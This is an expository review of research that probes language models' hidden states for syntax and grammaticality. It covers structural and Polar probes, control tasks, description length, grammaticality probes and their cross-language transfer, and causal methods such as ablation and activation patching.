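The probe treats each link as an arrow from one word to the other, B(h_u − h_v). As before, training makes the squared length of the arrow match the number of links between the words. It also makes arrows for the same relation, such as subject and verb, point the same way, and puts arrows for different relations at right angles. The researchers average the training arrows for each relation to get a reference arrow. To classify a new link, they find the reference arrow closest to parallel with the new arrow, in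 either direction. They then identify the head by checking whether the two arrows point the same way or opposite ways.

They tested this on 10,000 links from English web text. The AUC here is the chance that two links of the same type are better aligned than two links of different types:

| What the researchers measured | AUC |
|---|---|
| Polar Probe | 0.95 |
| Hidden states without any probe | 0.80 |
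| Structural probe | 0.74 |
| Polar Probe on an untrained model | 0.50 |

Diego-Simón and colleagues think hidden states reach 0.80 without a probe because words of the same class, such as nouns, lie near each other. An arrow from a noun to a verb would then look like other noun-to-verb arrows whatever the sentence. This clustering probably also explains part of the Polar Probe's 0.95. Getting a whole link right, with the correct two words, type and direction, is harder. The probe did so for 63% of links in Llama 2 and 61% in Mistral, both base models with 7 billion parameters, and for 70% in a large version of BERT.

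### Where the trees go wrong

In ordinary text, most links join words that are close together, so an average score says little about the difficult ones. To study these separately, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural and Polar Probes on 11,827 hand-annotated sentences from blogs, reviews and other web pages. They used one middle layer of each of the same three models. Then they tested the probes on further web text and on 80,000 sentences that a program had built from templates. The templates came in three main shapes, each with one to three levels:

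- phrases after the subject: "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves"
- clauses inside clauses: "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves"
- clauses one after another: "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves"

In some sentences, the program put adverbs between the subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". Adverbs increase the distance without adding another noun, so the researchers could separate the effect of distance from the effect of extra nouns. For every template, they checked whether the probe's tree linked the subject to its verb.

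Distance mattered most, and accuracy was already about 0.4 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 when the verb was the third word after its subject. Depth, the number of links between a word and the top of the tree, also mattered. In web text, links ten levels down were no easier to recover with a probe than from the untouched hidden states.

A single extra noun, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", was enough to make the Polar Probe produce more wrong trees than right ones. It tended to link "moves" to both nouns. It made more mistakes when the nouns were both singular or both plural, so that either could have agreed with the verb, and when the verb had the wrong ending. People make similar errors in such sentences, but a single short phrase seldom confuses them about who is moving.

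The probes' accuracy hardly depended on how predictable the words were. In web text, the probes recovered links between surprising words about as well as those between expected ones. In the template sentences, surprisal had small effects, in opposite directions for the head and for the word attached to it. This is some evidence that the trees are more than a by-product of which words the model expects. A measure of structure that hardly varies with surprisal is useful because, in the previous section, surprisal could not separate bad grammar from odd meaning.

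The team could not say whether the errors came from the models or from the probes. Links between adjacent words dominate the training data, which biases a probe towards linking neighbours. The models might also store long links in a form that no single grid B can extract, or not store them at all. Language models do well on most minimal pairs that test agreement, so a probe that attaches "moves" to "cat" is weak evidence that the model made the same mistake.

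Vigneaux and colleagues compared probes' accuracy across types of link. The probes did best on near-fixed expressions such as "up to" and worst on links between whole clauses, as between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". The usual distance between the linked words and the variety of the head words accounted for most of the differences between link types. Subject links, for example, can have almost any verb as their head. In all five models, accuracy depended on how much those verbs resemble each other. That similarity should not matter if the models represented "subject of" as a fully abstract relation, so the result suggests that the recoverable structure is still partly tied to particular words.

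Other researchers now use the structural probe to study finer questions of grammar. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), the differences of interest are about 5–20% of the average distance between the words, so the probe's bias towards neighbouring words could easily distort them.

### How 95% accuracy can mean little

Suppose that a probe has to decide whether each of 1,000 words in a text is a noun or a verb. Say that 900 of them are words like "mouse", which are always the same, and that 100 are words like "walk", which can be either. The invented scores below belong to two probes:

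| | 900 fixed words | 100 ambiguous words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that memorised a word list | 900 right | 50 right | 95% |
| Probe that reads grammar from context | 855 right | 95 right | 95% |

Both probes score 95% overall, but the first performs at chance on every word whose label depends on the sentence, so its score is no evidence that the hidden states contain grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the same danger with the word "walk", which a probe can learn to label "verb" without any information about its role in the sentence.

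Hidden states make such memorising easy because they usually still contain the identity of the word, and they may contain the whole sentence in a scrambled form. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the hidden states preserve all the information in the sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. The probe could work out the grammar itself, just as a program trained on the plain text could. In that case, a good score shows only that the probe has learned grammar.

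The simplest safeguard is a baseline that uses only surface words. The same probe is trained on the model's input layer, where each word has its own list of numbers but no information from its context. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), a probe for parts of speech (noun, verb, adjective and so on) scored 93.7% on that layer and 97.5% on the next. Only the 3.8-point gain is evidence that the model used context. For trees, a comparable baseline links each word to the next one. In "The mouse by the cat moves", this gets two of the five links right without any model. The probes of Diego-Simón and colleagues did far better than a similar baseline that used word distance.

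A probe can also be tested on an untrained model, which has the same design but random internal numbers. The untrained model's internal states still carry information about which word is which, so a probe that does well on them must be relying on word identity. Voita and Titov note that trained models often have a surprisingly small advantage in accuracy over untrained ones. The Polar Probe passes this check, with an AUC of 0.50, or chance level, on the untrained model. The model trained on shuffled sentences is a stricter comparison, because it has learned a great deal about words and lacks only their order.

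### Control tasks and the size of the probe

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise. They made a control task by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels. "Mouse" might be labelled an adverb, and it would keep that label everywhere it appeared. No model could have learned these labels from text, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real part-of-speech labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

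The experiment used ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates most transformers. The table shows a linear probe, which only adds up weighted numbers, and two small neural networks with one intermediate layer each.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 intermediate units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 intermediate units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

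All three probes score about equally well on the real labels. But the large network could score almost as well on nonsense labels, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking it to 10 units barely lowered its score on the real task and removed much of its capacity to memorise. This is the main argument for simple probes, and it helps explain why structural probes use only a grid of numbers.

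On trees, the large network had negative selectivity. It found a word's head 92.3% of the time but scored 93.0% on a control task. In the control, each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, and it kept that assignment in every sentence.

Selectivity can also change which layer of a model looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which would give a probe there a small advantage unrelated to grammar.

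High selectivity is weaker evidence that a model encodes a property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, suggests. The control measures how easily a probe can memorise words, but the probe could still be relying on sentence length, topic or position. Researchers have to build a control for each shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position, in a study of models' written reasoning. One of its controls gives the same random label to all hidden states at a given position, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, so position alone could not explain their success.

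Two papers also raise problems with the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task, which makes the task unnaturally simple and best solved by pure memorisation. Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised, not that it did. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the measure seems to have failed. A probe that works by prompting the language model scored about 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random ones, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper pointed the opposite way. The likely reason is that the control assumes all the memorising happens in the probe, while prompting also draws on the model's own abilities.

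### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov measured how much work a probe needs to reach its accuracy, expressed as a description length in bits. If two people both have the hidden states for a text but only one has the labels, the description length is the number of bits in the shortest message that person can use to send the labels to the other.

The sender starts by transmitting the labels for the first 0.1% of the text without any compression. Both people then train the same probe on those labels. From here on the probe's predictions shorten the message, because each label costs only its surprisal under the probe. After each batch they retrain on everything sent so far. The length of the message is:

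total bits = first batch without compression + surprisal of each later batch under the probe trained on all earlier ones

If the parts of speech are clearly separated in the hidden states, the probe needs only a few examples before it can encode the rest of the message in few bits. If it has to memorise each word separately, it needs many bits for much longer, because words it has not seen keep appearing.

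Voita and Titov tried this on ELMo, using a larger probe and Hewitt and Liang's random labels. The text had about 950,000 words, and the labels would have taken more than 5,000 kilobits to send without a probe.

| Layer and labels | Accuracy | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer, real labels | 93.7% | 173 kilobits |
| Input layer, random labels | 96.3% | 302 kilobits |
| First layer, real labels | 97.5% | 96 kilobits |
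| First layer, random labels | 91.9% | 515 kilobits |

On the input layer, accuracy is higher for the random labels than for the real ones, but the random labels take nearly twice as many bits to encode. On the first layer, the accuracies are less than six points apart, but the random labels take more than five times as many bits. Description length also shows the contribution of context more clearly. Moving from the input layer to the first layer raises accuracy on the real labels by only 3.8 points but almost halves their description length. The results changed little when Voita and Titov varied the size of the probe, whereas selectivity depends heavily on it.

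A short description length does not guarantee that the probe has found grammar, since a simple shortcut is also easy to learn. If every verb in a test set happened to be the last word of its sentence, a probe could identify verbs by position and need very few bits.

In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues reviewed 274 studies that probed language models and found that about three quarters relied on trained classifiers. They then assembled 208 datasets, ran linear probes on 59 models, and checked the results with control tasks and description length. The probes recovered word forms and sentence structure better than meaning, reasoning or the organisation of longer texts.

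### Testing probes on new material

A shortcut that works on one collection of sentences may fail on another, so tests on unfamiliar material are among the most informative. Nonsense words are a severe test of this kind. A reader who sees "The blick by the dax wugs" can tell that the blick is doing the wugging, using only the word order, the words "the" and "by", and the ending "-s".

Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell tested probes on sentences with nonsense words in 2021, and Diego-Simón and colleagues cite their result that good probe performance did not carry over to such sentences. The finding that predictability hardly affects probes led Diego-Simón and colleagues to expect good results on nonsensical sentences made of real words. The two findings are compatible if probes rely partly on knowing each word's class. In Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the combinations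 are surprising but the words are familiar. A probe can recognise "ideas" as a noun and "sleep" as a verb from the words alone, which narrows down the possible links between words, but nonsense words take this help away.

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) shows that even success on new material can be misleading. A rhetorical question, such as "Who would ever agree with this?", makes a point rather than asking for information. The team used 4,997 labelled questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit to train linear probes on the hidden states of two large models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe defines a direction, and the further a hidden state lies along it, the more rhetorical the question should be.

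Within each collection, the better probes separated rhetorical from ordinary questions with an AUC of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. When tested on the other collection, the probes still reached about 0.7 to 0.8. This could mean that the models have one internal direction for "rhetorical question" and that both probes found it.

The directions themselves do not support this. The similarity between the Twitter and Reddit directions was only about 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The two probes also ranked different questions as the most rhetorical. The top fifth of one ranking often shared fewer than about a third of its questions with the top fifth of the other, when chance would give a fifth.

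Height and vocabulary similarly each separate adults from children well, but the tallest people seldom have the largest vocabularies. Yao and colleagues examined the top Reddit posts under each direction to see what the two probes might be using. The direction learned from Reddit gave high scores to long arguments in which rhetorical questions introduce each new step. The direction learned from Twitter gave high scores to short outbursts such as "Wait, what?", and its second-ranked post contained genuine requests for information. The top 1% of posts averaged 189 tokens under the Reddit direction and 126 under the Twitter one.

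Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers calculate a direction. Even within a single collection, they got different results from subtracting the average for ordinary questions from the average for rhetorical ones and from training a classifier. The two resulting directions had few top-ranked questions in common, which is a further reason to doubt that either is the model's own representation. The same problem applies to probes for dialect or register. If a probe works on both tweets and novels, the hidden states contain usable clues in both, but the clues could differ, and a concept like "informal" may correspond to several directions.

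### Comparing probes with what models do

If probes measure how well a model represents sentence structure, models with better probe scores should also do better on tests of grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of tree probe on each model and compared the probe scores with the model's accuracy on BLiMP, the collection of minimal pairs. To keep familiar words from helping the probes, they first subtracted each word's input embedding from its hidden state.

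None of the three probes predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. For individual pairs, the researchers checked whether the probe had found the link that decides the answer, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's success matched the model's only 40–60% of the time. Probe performance was clearly related to BLiMP accuracy in one area of grammar, the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to. This may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained to recover similarities in word meaning, with no information about trees, could also correlate strongly with a single BLiMP test. The absence of an overall relation is only moderately strong evidence, since many models have similar BLiMP scores, which leaves little variation to predict.

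A probe can also recover information about a sentence when the model answers wrongly. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is the one who is supposed to leave, although Mary is the nearer name. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found that a probe picked the right person in 90% of such sentences in a small Qwen model, while the model answered only 25% correctly. They tested only 24 sentences of this type, across three languages, and reported the best result from many layers, so the 90% is probably too high. The model's score was well below the 50% expected from guessing, which is consistent with it usually choosing the nearer name.

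## Do models tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences internally, apart from how likely they are?

People can recognise a sentence as grammatical even if they would never expect to hear it. Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, argues that language models cannot separate what is grammatical from what is likely, and calls the distinction "entirely foreign" to them. Katzir was replying to the psychologist Steven Piantadosi, who had proposed models like GPT-3 as serious theories of how the human mind handles language.

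Katzir argues that a model can judge how good a sentence is only by its likelihood, so it will tend to prefer a likely but ungrammatical continuation to an unlikely but grammatical one. In April 2023, Katzir gave GPT-4 the words "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. Only "destroys" agrees with "duck", but GPT-4 chose "are".

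Katzir offers the exchange only as an illustration and accepts that later models may do better. Models can be worse at answering questions about language than at predicting it, so one answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a model has learned. The probabilities models assign are better evidence for Katzir's position. In an example from Futrell (2026), GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable, presumably because its words are more common.

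But a model's hidden states could separate two things that its output mixes, such as how common a message is and how likely a slip is, from Hu and colleagues' theory. If so, a probe should find a signal of grammaticality in the hidden states that is not just likelihood. Two studies from 2026 looked for such a signal.

### A probe trained on damaged sentences

For *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Yingshan Susan Wang and colleagues made ungrammatical sentences by damaging copies of 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They inserted one to five random words, deleted one to five words, or shuffled five neighbouring words. Shuffling turned "It was jolly of you to make up your mind to come" into "It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come". When they had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 judge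 a sample, it rejected about 94% of the damaged copies.

This method doesn't need a linguist to label sentences, but it builds in one standard of what counts as grammatical. For example, deleting "to be" from "The car needs to be washed" produces "The car needs washed", which is normal in some dialects, but the probe would learn to treat it as an error.

The probe uses one hidden state per sentence, at the last token, which is usually a full stop. By that point the model has processed the whole sentence. The probe computes

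score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, plus a constant b. The function σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that intact sentences score near 1 and damaged ones near 0. The team trained a probe on every layer of six base models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and kept the layer that did best on damaged sentences held back from training. This was usually near the middle, such as layer 18 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B.

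They then tested the probes on sentences that linguists designed or collected. Besides BLiMP, they used the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which has more than 10,000 single sentences, and SyntaxGym, a smaller set built around particular constructions. For comparison, they scored the same sentences by average log probability per token, which worked better than total log probability. The table gives approximate ranges over the six models.

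| Test | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, accuracy on pairs | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.63–0.69 | 0.75–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.51–0.54 | 0.57–0.69 |

The AUC figures matter most here because they compare sentences that may convey different messages. In Gemma-2-9B, the grammatical member of a pair like "this book" and "these book" is the more probable one 93% of the time. When the same sentences are pooled, the AUC is only 0.63 for probability but 0.96 for the probe. The hidden states therefore contain much of the information needed to judge whether a single sentence is grammatical, and string probability obscures it.

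The probe is still far from reliable, since an AUC of 0.75 means it gets one comparison in four wrong. In all six models, it also did worse than probability on two kinds of BLiMP pair. One kind tests whether words like "herself" match the noun they refer to. The other tests ellipsis, where a speaker leaves out words that the listener can fill in, as in "Ann read one long book and Sam read two".

The team also reversed the experiment, training probes on BLiMP and testing them on the damaged sentences. These probes reached an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. BLiMP's errors are mostly subtle and the damage is crude, so the models must represent the two in partly similar ways. But crude damage is easy to detect, so this result is less impressive than success on BLiMP.

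Wang and colleagues then asked how many of a model's internal numbers, which they call neurons, a probe needs. They pooled the numbers from all layers and used a training method that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero. At the strictest setting, the probe kept 0.01% of the neurons, or about 13 of the 131,000 in Llama-3.1-8B, and still worked well on BLiMP. Random sets of the same size also carried some of the signal, though less. This fits better with a signal spread over much of the network, and stronger in some places than others, than with the team's suggestion that grammaticality may be confined to a handful of neurons.

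### A probe made of two averages

Jane Li and Najoung Kim chose a much simpler probe for *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical sentences, averaged those of ungrammatical ones, and subtracted:

θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

The result, θ, is the direction from the ungrammatical average to the grammatical one. To classify a new sentence, the probe multiplies each number in the sentence's hidden state, x, by the corresponding number in θ and adds up the products. It classifies the sentence as grammatical if the sum is above zero.

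As an invented example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, each measured from the overall average. If grammatical sentences average (1, −0.5) and ungrammatical ones (−1, 0.5), then θ, the difference between the two averages, is (2, −1). A new sentence at (0.4, 0.2) scores 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is positive, so the probe classifies it as grammatical. The probe never adjusts its weights to correct mistakes, so it has little opportunity to learn grammar by itself.

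Li and Kim took hidden states from only the last layer of 25 base models, which had between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. They built each probe from 1,600 example sentences, drawn at first from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, and tested it on the 67 sets of BLiMP. They counted a probe as successful on a set if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least five points.

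The probe succeeded on 9 of 67 sets (13.4%) in the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 63 (94.0%) in the best, Qwen3-14B. In every model except the smallest, it succeeded on at least 27 sets. However, a probe could succeed on a set with an accuracy of only about 56%. Even in the five models with the clearest signal, average accuracy on English was about 67%.

For 40 of the BLiMP sets, annotations mark the word at which a sentence goes wrong, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". Li and Kim trained separate probes on hidden states just before this word, at the word, and at the end of the sentence. Before the error, no model showed a signal, and accuracy stayed within three points of chance. The words before the error are identical in pairs like this one, so this result mainly confirms that the method does not produce false positives. All 25 models showed a signal at the error and at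 the end of the sentence, which is more informative because it shows that the signal appears as soon as the sentence goes wrong.

They also tested each of the 40 probes on all 40 sets. For example, a probe built from errors with "ever" had to detect errors of agreement. In the average model, 56% of these combinations succeeded at the end of the sentence, and leaving out tests within the same area of grammar lowered that rate by only about two points. Accuracy was nearly seven points higher within an area than across areas, and it was also higher between sets with similar sentence lengths and vocabulary. Li and Kim estimated that without this similarity, accuracy would still be well above chance. Different errors therefore seem to move a hidden state partly in a shared direction and partly in directions specific to each kind of error.

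It is unclear why next-word prediction would produce a shared direction. Li and Kim mention a proposal by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues that true statements tend to occur near other true ones and false statements near false ones, so a model predicts better if it tracks which kind it is reading. Grammatical errors may cluster in the same way, for instance in a badly scanned book or a language learner's blog. Detecting them would then help a model predict the text, much as inferring its language variety does. Another possible explanation is that the training text includes grammar lessons and linguistics papers that mark sentences as wrong. Researchers could test both explanations on models with public training data, such as Pythia and OLMo.

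### Setting likelihood against grammar

Ungrammatical sentences are usually less likely than grammatical ones, and inserting random words makes a sentence very unlikely. Either probe could therefore have learned to detect how unlikely a sentence is.

Wang and colleagues compared the probe's ranking of sentences with their ranking by probability. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the correlation was between 0.09 and 0.47, depending on the model and the test. Even a perfect measure of grammaticality should correlate somewhat with probability, because writers mostly follow the grammar.

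They also gave the probe each sentence's average log probability as an extra input, but this brought no consistent improvement. Probability may not help the probe classify sentences, or the probe may already have been getting it from the hidden state. The second explanation is possible because another probe could predict average log probability from the same layer, accounting for 51% to 73% of its variation. The grammar probe thus had access to likelihood, and its weak correlation with probability suggests only that it did not rely heavily on that information.

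Li and Kim ran a more direct test by training a probe on sentences chosen so that the ungrammatical ones were more likely than the grammatical ones. They took the ungrammatical examples from the most probable fifth of the ungrammatical sentences and the grammatical examples from the least probable fifth of the grammatical ones. A probe that learned likelihood from these examples would label unlikely sentences grammatical, and would score at or below chance on ordinary test sentences.

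Accuracy hardly changed. It fell by 3.19 points in the worst-affected model and rose in some others, by as much as 6.12 points. Reversing the selection, which made likelihood a helpful clue, also had little effect, with changes between −2.61 and +1.53 points. A three-point loss is not trivial for a probe that scores 67%, since it is about a fifth of the margin over chance. But likelihood cannot be the main thing these probes detect, and these results are the clearest evidence against Katzir's claim in either study.

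### Setting plausibility against grammar

A sentence can also be odd because it describes something strange. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested whether models give plausible events a higher probability than implausible ones, using 1,215 pairs of grammatical sentences such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". Wang and colleagues' grammar probe did substantially worse than string probability on these pairs. Since the probe beat probability on grammar but not here, it seems not to be simply a better detector of anything odd.

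Li and Kim tested whether grammar probes also work on other distinctions, and the reverse, using 26 sets of English sentences that differ in something other than grammar. The sets contrast probable events with improbable or impossible ones, true statements with false ones, or sentences that people rated high or low for qualities such as how easy they are to picture. Grammar probes succeeded on these sets in 11.2% of cases, and probes trained on these sets succeeded on grammar in 11.5%. Probes trained on one grammar set and tested on another succeeded in 56%. The overlap was concentrated in a few sets, and GPT-2 Large showed the most.

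To see how this overlap affects the grammar probe, they used SCaMP, a collection of tests that each have a plausible and an implausible version. Every sentence in the implausible version is nonsensical, including the grammatical ones, like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". If a probe trained on sensible sentences tracked how good a sentence sounds, it would struggle to separate the sentences in the implausible version, since they all sound bad. Accuracy was only 1.06 points lower on average than in the plausible version, and the largest drop in any model was 4.34 points. About 90% of the probes that succeeded on the plausible version of a test also succeeded on the implausible one.

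A further test removed the overlap altogether. If φ is the direction for something like plausibility, one can subtract from θ the part that points along φ:

θ′ = θ − [(θ · φ) / (φ · φ)] φ

The new direction, θ′, is at a right angle to φ, so moving a hidden state along φ no longer changes its grammar score. Li and Kim did this twice for each grammar probe, first with the average direction of all 26 other sets and then with the single direction most similar to θ. The probes worked about as well as before, except in some of the smaller models. When they instead subtracted the average direction of 26 other grammar probes, the probe could no longer tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

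The last result shows that the subtraction can destroy a probe, so the survival of the others is informative. It also confirms that the grammar probes share a direction mostly separate from plausibility, truth and the rated qualities. Li and Kim still describe their probes as detecting a mixture of grammaticality and general acceptability, mainly grammaticality. They plan to try nonsense words next, which would be a harder test because earlier probes for sentence trees did poorly on them.

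### From English to other languages

If the direction a probe finds in English also works in another language, it cannot depend on particular English words. Wang and colleagues tested their English-trained probes on six other languages without further training. Gemma-2-9B gave the best results of the four models they tried.

| Language and measure | Sentence probability | English-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
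| Swedish, AUC | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch, AUC | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Dutch, accuracy on pairs | 86% | 84% |
| Italian, AUC | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian, AUC | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese, AUC | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese, AUC | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Chinese, accuracy on pairs | 62% | 75% |

The Swedish score probably overstates the probe's ability, because the ungrammatical sentences in that test were made by deleting a word or swapping two neighbours, which is close to the errors the probe was trained on. The Russian score is lower but more informative, because probability does slightly worse than chance there, meaning that the ungrammatical sentences tend to be a little more likely per token than the grammatical ones. The probe still ranks the grammatical sentences higher more often than not, as it does in the other three models.

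On Dutch minimal pairs, probability did better than the probe by two to nine points in all four models, although the probe had the higher AUC on the same sentences. Minimal pairs cancel out most of what makes probability a poor guide to grammaticality, so it is not surprising that the probe's advantage is smaller or absent there. The probe also transferred less well in the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, where its AUC was only 0.01 or 0.02 higher than probability's for Dutch, Italian and Chinese, and the same for Japanese.

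Probes trained on other languages transferred less well than the English ones. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because English makes up so much of the models' training text. Li and Kim found that transfer also depends on the model. They trained probes on English and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese in five of their strongest models. In the two Llama models, these probes succeeded almost as often as probes trained on the test language. In OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, they succeeded much less often, although probes trained within each language showed that these models separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. A model can therefore distinguish them in two languages without using the same direction for both.

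### Do probes do better than probabilities?

The two studies agree that the distinction exists but seem to disagree about how well a probe measures it. On BLiMP pairs, Wang and colleagues' probe was more accurate than string probability in every model. Li and Kim made the same comparison, counting how often their probe scored the grammatical sentence in each pair higher, and found that probability generally did better. The two studies' set-ups differ in several ways.

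| | Wang and colleagues | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | a learned weight for each number | difference between two averages |
| Training sentences | up to 80,000, half of them damaged | 1,600, from linguistics publications |
| Layer | the best one, usually near the middle | the last one |
| Model size | 1 to 9 billion parameters | 14 million to 14 billion parameters |
| Probe's lead over probability on BLiMP pairs | about +1 to +13 points | −13.4 to +6.9 points |

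The type of probe matters because hidden states vary for many reasons besides grammar. For example, one number in the hidden state might differ slightly between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences but vary far more with sentence length. A learned probe can give that number a small weight, or use another number to correct for length. A probe based on the difference of averages makes no such adjustment, so variation in length makes it less accurate.

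The last layer is probably a poor place to look. The model is about to predict what follows the full stop, so information about the finished sentence may be less prominent there than in the middle layers, where Wang and colleagues got their best results. Li and Kim kept the layer fixed to see how much a minimal probe could recover, and expected lower scores as a result.

Model size accounts for much of the variation in Li and Kim's results. Their probe did far worse than probability in small models, but the gap narrowed as models grew, and the probe did better in some of the largest. The correlation between the probe's relative performance and the logarithm of model size was 0.79. Eight of their 25 models have fewer than a billion parameters, while Wang and colleagues tested none that small. Nobody has yet varied the probe, the layer and the training sentences one at a time on the same models,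 so how much each contributes is unknown.

Even if one measure did better overall, that result would hide large differences between areas of grammar. In Li and Kim's results, the probe did better than probability on some BLiMP sets in nearly all models, and worse on others just as consistently. Wang and colleagues' results were also uneven, with weak spots in ellipsis and words like "herself". Researchers who used only one of the two measures would underestimate what models have learned about some constructions.

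Katzir's description fits the smallest models best. Pythia-14m gives the grammatical sentence in BLiMP pairs a higher probability more often than chance, but its hidden states showed a usable grammaticality signal on only 9 of BLiMP's 67 sets. Larger models do have a signal that isn't a copy of likelihood, but likelihood could still determine what they write. A model's hidden states might mark "are" as an error after the duck and the horses while the model still gives it a higher probability than "destroys". A probe cannot rule this out because it doesn't change the model's predictions.

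## Do models use the grammatical information that is found inside them?

A probe can find information that a model never uses. Suppose a model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and, at "cabinet", copies information from "keys" to predict whether the next verb is plural. It may also copy the fact that keys are made of metal. A probe for "metal" would then succeed at "cabinet", although metal has nothing to do with the choice between "is" and "are". To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether its predictions change.

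Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether very small transformers use the information that probes find in them. They trained the models on nested brackets such as "([{}])", in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could recover how many brackets were open at each point, but removing that information from the hidden states hardly affected accuracy. Blocking a closing bracket's attention to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one. Further tests suggested, however, that the attention step does use the count of open brackets to locate the partner.

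*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap in a much larger model, Gemma-2-9B, with a probe that separates true statements from false ones. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a few active features out of many. The features that mattered most to the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that mattered most to the model's answers. Switching off the shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

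### Three ways to change a model's internal values

Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model might assign a probability of 0.30 to "are" as the next word and 0.03 to "is" (these numbers are invented). The model then rates "are" as 10 times as likely as "is".

Ablation switches off part of the model. The researcher sets some of the numbers in the hidden states to zero and runs the sentence again. If the preference for "are" falls to 2 to 1, those numbers contributed to agreement or to something that agreement depends on. Damage almost anywhere can make a model worse, so researchers also switch off random parts of the same size for comparison. Some researchers use an average value instead of zero, because a part may never be zero in normal use.

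Activation patching replaces a value with one from another sentence:

1. Run "The key to the cabinet" and save the model's internal values.
2. Run "The keys to the cabinet", but replace the value at one place with the saved one.
3. Compare the new probabilities of "is" and "are".

Researchers can patch the output of a single attention head. Each layer has several heads, and each head draws information from its own selection of earlier words. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) uses patching to map the heads that matter for agreement and compare the maps between languages.

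Say that the patched run gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" 0.05. The model now prefers "is" by 4 to 1. A common score for the effect is

log [ P(are) / P(is) before the patch × P(is) / P(are) after it ]

which here is log(10 × 4), or about 3.7. A patch that changes nothing scores log(10 × 1/10), which is zero. Since the two sentences differ only in "key" and "keys", a high score means that the patched place carries information about that difference to the verb.

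One place can hold many kinds of information at once, and patching swaps them all. Distributed alignment search swaps only one direction in the hidden state. If b is the hidden state from the "keys" sentence and s is the one from the "key" sentence, then

new b = b + (s · a − b · a) a

where a is a direction of length 1, and s · a measures how far s lies along it. Suppose that b = (2, 1), s = (1, −2) and a = (0.6, 0.8). Along a, b measures 2 and s measures −1. The formula turns b into (0.2, −1.4), which also measures −1 along a but is unchanged at right angles to it. The effect is the same as rotating the axes until one of them lines up with grammatical number, then swapping that one coordinate.

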